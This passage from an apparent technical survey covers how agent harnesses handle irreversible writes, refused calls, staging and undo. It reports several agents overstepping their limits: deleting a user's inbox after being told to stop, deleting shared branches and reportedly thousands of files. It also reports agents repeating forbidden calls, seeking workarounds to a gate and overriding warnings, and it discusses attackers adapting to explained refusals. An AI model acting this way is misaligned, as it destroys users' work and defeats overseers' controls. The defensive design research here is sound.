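Errors that nobody can undo matter most. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to read. An "ask" rule in the harness would have held each deletion until she answered.

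In one case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program's code. The agent also deleted branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the local copies. No rule required the agent to ask before deleting anything shared.

The largest reported loss is also the least certain. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The claim comes from a Reddit post that its author or the site has since removed. If it is accurate, a sandbox limited to the project folder would not have helped, because the files were inside it. A limit on the number of deletions might have helped, but only if the harness could count them before they became permanent,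 and the text of a single command may not show how many files it will delete.

### Asking about what can't be undone

Asking about every action uses up attention on harmless ones. A harness could instead ask only when a mistake would be hard to reverse. If L is the loss that would remain after any attempt to undo the action, and t is the cost of interrupting the user, a question is worthwhile when

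d × c × L > t

where d is again the chance that the action is dangerous and c the chance that the user rejects it if so. Among Anthropic's testers, c fell from about 17% to 5% as prompts accumulated. At 5%, the possible loss has to be 3.4 times as large to justify the same interruption. Each needless question therefore makes the important ones less useful.

In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computations, agents can read freely and edit the user's project files without asking. They must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home folder, because such a write could change their own permissions. The user must always confirm a job before an agent submits it, even after turning off questions about routine commands.

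It is hard to know which actions can be undone. A command that discards recent edits destroys work unless the user has saved those edits in version control. Anthropic now gives its classifier the project's current state before such commands. Labels attached to tools in advance are less dependable. Yan had a model sort tools by consequence from their descriptions. With those labels, a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped.

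Reversible actions also need permission. An agent has no right to delete a colleague's files without it, though the colleague might recover them. Even with the scope stated, Codex's checker approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized and medium risk. In 15 of those cases, its reasons mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

For the airline, the agent could look up reservations and draft replies without asking anyone. The coded gate would still refuse the six-day-old ticket, since a person needn't be asked about a rule that code can check. A clerk would see only requests that the rules don't settle and that are hard to reverse, such as an unusual refund. Each request should include the booking record as well as the customer's story, so that the clerk can check the story. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact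 changes to their code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without checking them.

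## What should happen after a write is refused or goes wrong?

When a gate rejects a write, the rejection usually goes back to the model as the result of the call, so it affects the next attempt. The agent may fetch a missing record and submit a valid call. It may repeat the forbidden call, as in the airline task that failed all five trials, until a retry limit ends the run. Or it may look for another way to get the same result, such as upgrading a ticket to business class to cancel it.

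### What to tell the agent

After rejecting the cancellation of the six-day-old ticket, the harness has five main options.

| Response | What the harness does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Returns "call rejected" | The agent can't tell a fixable mistake from a forbidden request |
| Reason | Returns "booked 144 hours ago, limit 24" | The agent may look for a way around the rule |
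| Next step | Returns "explain the 24-hour rule to the customer" | Bad advice may mislead the agent |
| End of the run | Stops and records why | Any legitimate part of the request stays undone |
| Person | Passes the case to a clerk | It takes up the clerk's time |

Telling an agent why its action was refused helps a little. Sankar and colleagues compared bare refusals with explained ones in their LeanGuard tests. Explanations reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. The smallest model tried each denied action 1.9 times on average without an explanation and 1.4 times with one. With explanations, agents later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. Task success rose by only two points, which could be chance.

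Some models repeat a faulty call even when the refusal gives a precise reason. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026), one model sent the same faulty call four more times after a refusal named the missing fields. Changing what the server accepted helped more than rewording its messages. According to the paper, the model copies the failed call because that call stays in the conversation, much as Verma's small models copied their failed programs.

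A refusal that suggests a next step gives the agent an alternative to repeating the blocked call. *MENTOR* (2026) calls it "stalling" when an agent repeats blocked calls until its budget runs out. In one of its tests, a rule system called AgentSpec blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs without offering an alternative, and five runs ended with no flight booked. MENTOR instead returns an exact call that the rules allow, either a missing earlier step or a corrected version of the blocked call.

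Advice can also make recovery worse. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) tested how agents recover from tool faults such as rate limits, and compared a guiding message with a neutral one. Among 104 pairs of GPT-4o mini runs in which both agents received their message, the guided agent did better in one pair and worse in 15. In all 15, it made no further tool calls, though it still had its tools. The pairs include only runs that reached the message, so the wording may not be the whole cause.

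The harness should also make clear whether a refusal is final. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) uses one message for an action that the agent should revise and another for a harmful task. Under the second, the agent must call no more tools and explain why. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the agent gets a limited number of corrected attempts. After that, the harness blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history.

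### Guiding the agent before it attempts a write

PolicyGuard, the reviewer that checks each proposed write against the conversation, tells the agent what is missing only after the agent tries to write. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) provides this help earlier. GPT-5.4 first turns the written policy into a graph of steps, such as identifying the customer, checking eligibility and getting consent. The airline's graph has 158 steps, 11 of which authorize a write tool.

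A second model, the verifier, runs after each customer message, before the agent replies. For each open request, it starts at the last recorded step, moves forward to the first incomplete one, and gives the agent an instruction for that step. A tool result must confirm facts such as the booking date, but the customer's word is enough for choices and consent. Ordinary code stores each request's current step and the list of unlocked write tools. For the customer who says she bought her ticket last night, the verifier would first instruct the agent to fetch the reservation, and then to refuse.

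The table shows pass^4 with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. ToolGuard is the set of generated Python checks described earlier.

| System | Airline | Airline, write tasks only | Retail | Telecom | Telecom, write tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 46.0% | 19.2% | 59.6% | 19.3% | 4.2% |
| ToolGuard | 52.0% | 19.2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 19.2% | 60.5% | 20.2% | 2.8% |
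| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 34.6% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 54.9% |

Only the telecom gain over PolicyGuard is clearly larger than chance would explain. Many telecom repairs happen on the customer's own phone, so the agent has to give instructions in the right order and check the result after each one. A gate on the agent's writes has nothing to inspect during most of this work. Kang and colleagues count 27 of the 50 telecom requirements as dependent on the order of steps, compared with two of 43 for the airline and one of 28 for retail.

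The system needed both the graph and the verifier to do well. The full system solved 67.5% of a smaller set of telecom tasks. It solved 32.5% when the agent had the graph in its own prompt and no verifier, and 35.0% when the verifier had the plain policy text instead of the graph.

The verifier ran 7.4 to 11.5 times per task to provide the guidance, adding $0.34 to $0.56 to the cost. An average airline conversation took about three and a half minutes instead of 36 seconds. In 10 of 18 failed telecom runs, the verifier wrongly told the agent to transfer the customer to a person when the policy allowed a repair.

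PolicyGuide's lock on write tools is also weaker than a gate. In the tested version, the harness blocks the first unauthorized write after each customer message, runs the verifier again, and then stops blocking until the next message. When Kang and colleagues replayed 13 saved situations and forced the agent to repeat the blocked write at once, all 13 repeats went through. Real agents may follow the advice instead, but in the test by Zhang, Kweon and Han, agents sometimes overrode a similar warning. A developer could combine PolicyGuide's instructions with a coded gate that stays closed.

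### Should the agent know that a rule stopped it?

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, argue for the opposite approach, in which the model never learns that a gate refused its call. The model writes a plan of tool calls, and a separate program runs it. Before each call, the program checks that the tool is on the permitted list, that the call's impact (0 for a read, 1 for a write, 2 for a deletion) is within the limits set for the tool and the task, and that an outside service approves the call. If any check fails, the model receives the same generic error as when a tool fails.

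They argue that an attacker who has taken over the agent through prompt injection can use each explained refusal to work out what to change on the next attempt. They cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), whose attacks got past 12 defences by adapting to them. But those defences relied on training, prompts and filters, not on checks in code outside the model.

How much an attacker gains from an explanation depends on the rule. If a gate blocks shell commands that match a text pattern, an agent that knows the pattern can reword the command. KAIJU uses patterns to classify shell commands. But an agent that knows the 24-hour rule still can't change the age of a six-day-old ticket. Even if the gate hides its reason, the agent can learn something from which attempts succeed.

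Concealing a rule from the agent also hurts honest users, because the agent can't explain a rule it doesn't know about. When a step fails, KAIJU asks a model for a replacement, which may use different arguments or another tool. It would treat a refusal the same way, and so might start the search for another route that concealment is meant to prevent.

The experiments don't settle how much to tell an agent about a refusal. Guerin and Guerin measured speed, completion and accuracy, but never attacked the gate or compared hidden refusals with visible ones. Sankar and colleagues' results suggest that withholding reasons has a downside, but their agents were still told that they had been refused. One compromise would be to name the missing steps that an honest customer could complete, and to record the details of pattern-based rules only in a developer log.

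### Holding writes back until the work is checked

A gate can also allow a write that turns out to be wrong. One protection is staging, in which the harness records the agent's changes but delays their effect until it has checked them together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) stages file changes in a private copy of the workspace, where only the agent sees them, and holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox. At the end of the task, the harness checks the whole set, including where the data in each message came from. It then either applies the changes and sends the messages, or discards everything.

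This catches problems that no single call reveals. In one case, a cleanup command stayed inside the permitted folder, so a sandbox would have allowed it. Cordon ran it on the copy, counted more deletions than the policy allowed and discarded them. A check like this might have prevented the reported loss of 48,218 files.

Cordon's designers built 45 risky tasks around the gaps it fills. An ordinary agent carried out the harmful action in all 45, imitations of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. Because the tasks were chosen this way, the perfect score is weak evidence of how well Cordon handles other risks. On ordinary tasks from two benchmarks, Cordon didn't lower the success rate. When a person approved every risky action, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

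Discarding a staged change took about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly in all 15 trials. A simple file restore with Git, the common version-control program, typically left 73 differences behind because Git ignores files it isn't tracking. The agent could not continue correctly in any trial after this kind of restore.

Staging doesn't work when the agent needs a real answer to continue, such as a hotel's confirmation that it has a room. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats actions differently depending on whether the harness can delay or reverse them. In its example, an agent books a hotel, a flight and a car and then emails a confirmation. The bookings go through immediately, but the harness holds the email and tells the agent it is queued. If the flight booking fails, the harness cancels the other bookings in reverse order and deletes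 the email.

Cancelling a booking in this way is a compensating action, a new write that offsets an earlier one. It may not restore everything. The hotel may charge a fee, and if the airline's agent cancels the wrong ticket, another customer may buy the seat before the agent can book it again.

In a test of 1,000 emails, Atomix released all 500 valid ones and none of the 500 it should have held back. Mohammadi and colleagues also made 30% of tool calls fail during 30 retail tasks. With Atomix, the agent finished 57% of the tasks without leaving duplicate or partial changes, compared with 0% to 7% for most other recovery methods. A simpler method, which replays the run from a saved checkpoint, reached 53%, or one task fewer, but restoring a checkpoint can't recall an email that has already been sent.

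The hardest failures to handle were calls that took effect but returned no reply. If a refund goes through but the confirmation is lost, a retry pays the customer twice. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique label sent with the request so that the payment service recognises a repeat and doesn't pay again. Without one, the harness should check whether the first call worked before retrying.

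Neither Atomix nor Cordon can determine by itself whether a change is right. Atomix relies on a separate check before the final step, and Cordon relies on its policy.

### Undoing a failed attempt and trying again

Some changes can be tested only on the live system. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built an agent that repairs failing cloud services. One role detects the failure and another diagnoses it, and neither can change anything. A third carries out a repair of at most 20 commands, and a fourth can undo it. The harness saves the starting state and measures severity before and after the repair:

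severity = w1 × alerts + w2 × broken service guarantees + w3 × failed machines

The weights w1, w2 and w3 are positive numbers. The harness keeps a repair if severity is no higher than before. Otherwise it reverses the repair's commands, starting with the last. In one example, severity rises from 15 to 30 after the agent installs a faulty program version, so the harness restores the earlier state, where severity was 15. The agent can then try up to nine more repairs.

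If only one role changes the system at a time and every undo is exact, severity after each completed attempt cannot exceed its starting level. To make undo possible, the harness rejects destructive commands or replaces them with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

The researchers tested what undo adds on 13 repair problems, using GPT-4o.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
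|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 |
| Undo before each retry | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 |

Retrying helped much more when each attempt started from a clean state. Without undo, the agent had to repair the damage from its earlier attempts as well as the original fault. With undo, it solved six more of the 13 problems at a slightly lower cost, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. The agent also solved half of the 18 problems in a second benchmark, but this is weaker evidence because it solved eight of them by restarting components, which worked only because the artificial faults disappeared after a restart.

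The guarantee covers only what the severity score measures. The harness will keep a repair that corrupts customer records without raising an alert. Severity can also rise during an attempt, and undoing the commands afterwards doesn't help customers who lost service in the meantime.

### Writes that nobody can undo

The harness can't undo a sent email, a published password or most bank transfers. The agent can send a correction or ask for the money back, but it can't make the recipient forget the message or return the payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions in advance by whether a later action can offset them fully, partly or not at all. Those in the last group need explicit authorization from a policy rule or a person.

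Few current systems have even the basic mechanisms for this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. Tool descriptions also seldom cover a tool's effects well enough. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, lets developers label a tool's behaviour. But *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) lists eight kinds of error in outside effects and finds that the standard labels don't fully express any of the capabilities needed to prevent them. Developers therefore have to classify each tool themselves, and if they mark a bank transfer as reversible, the harness will send it before the final check.
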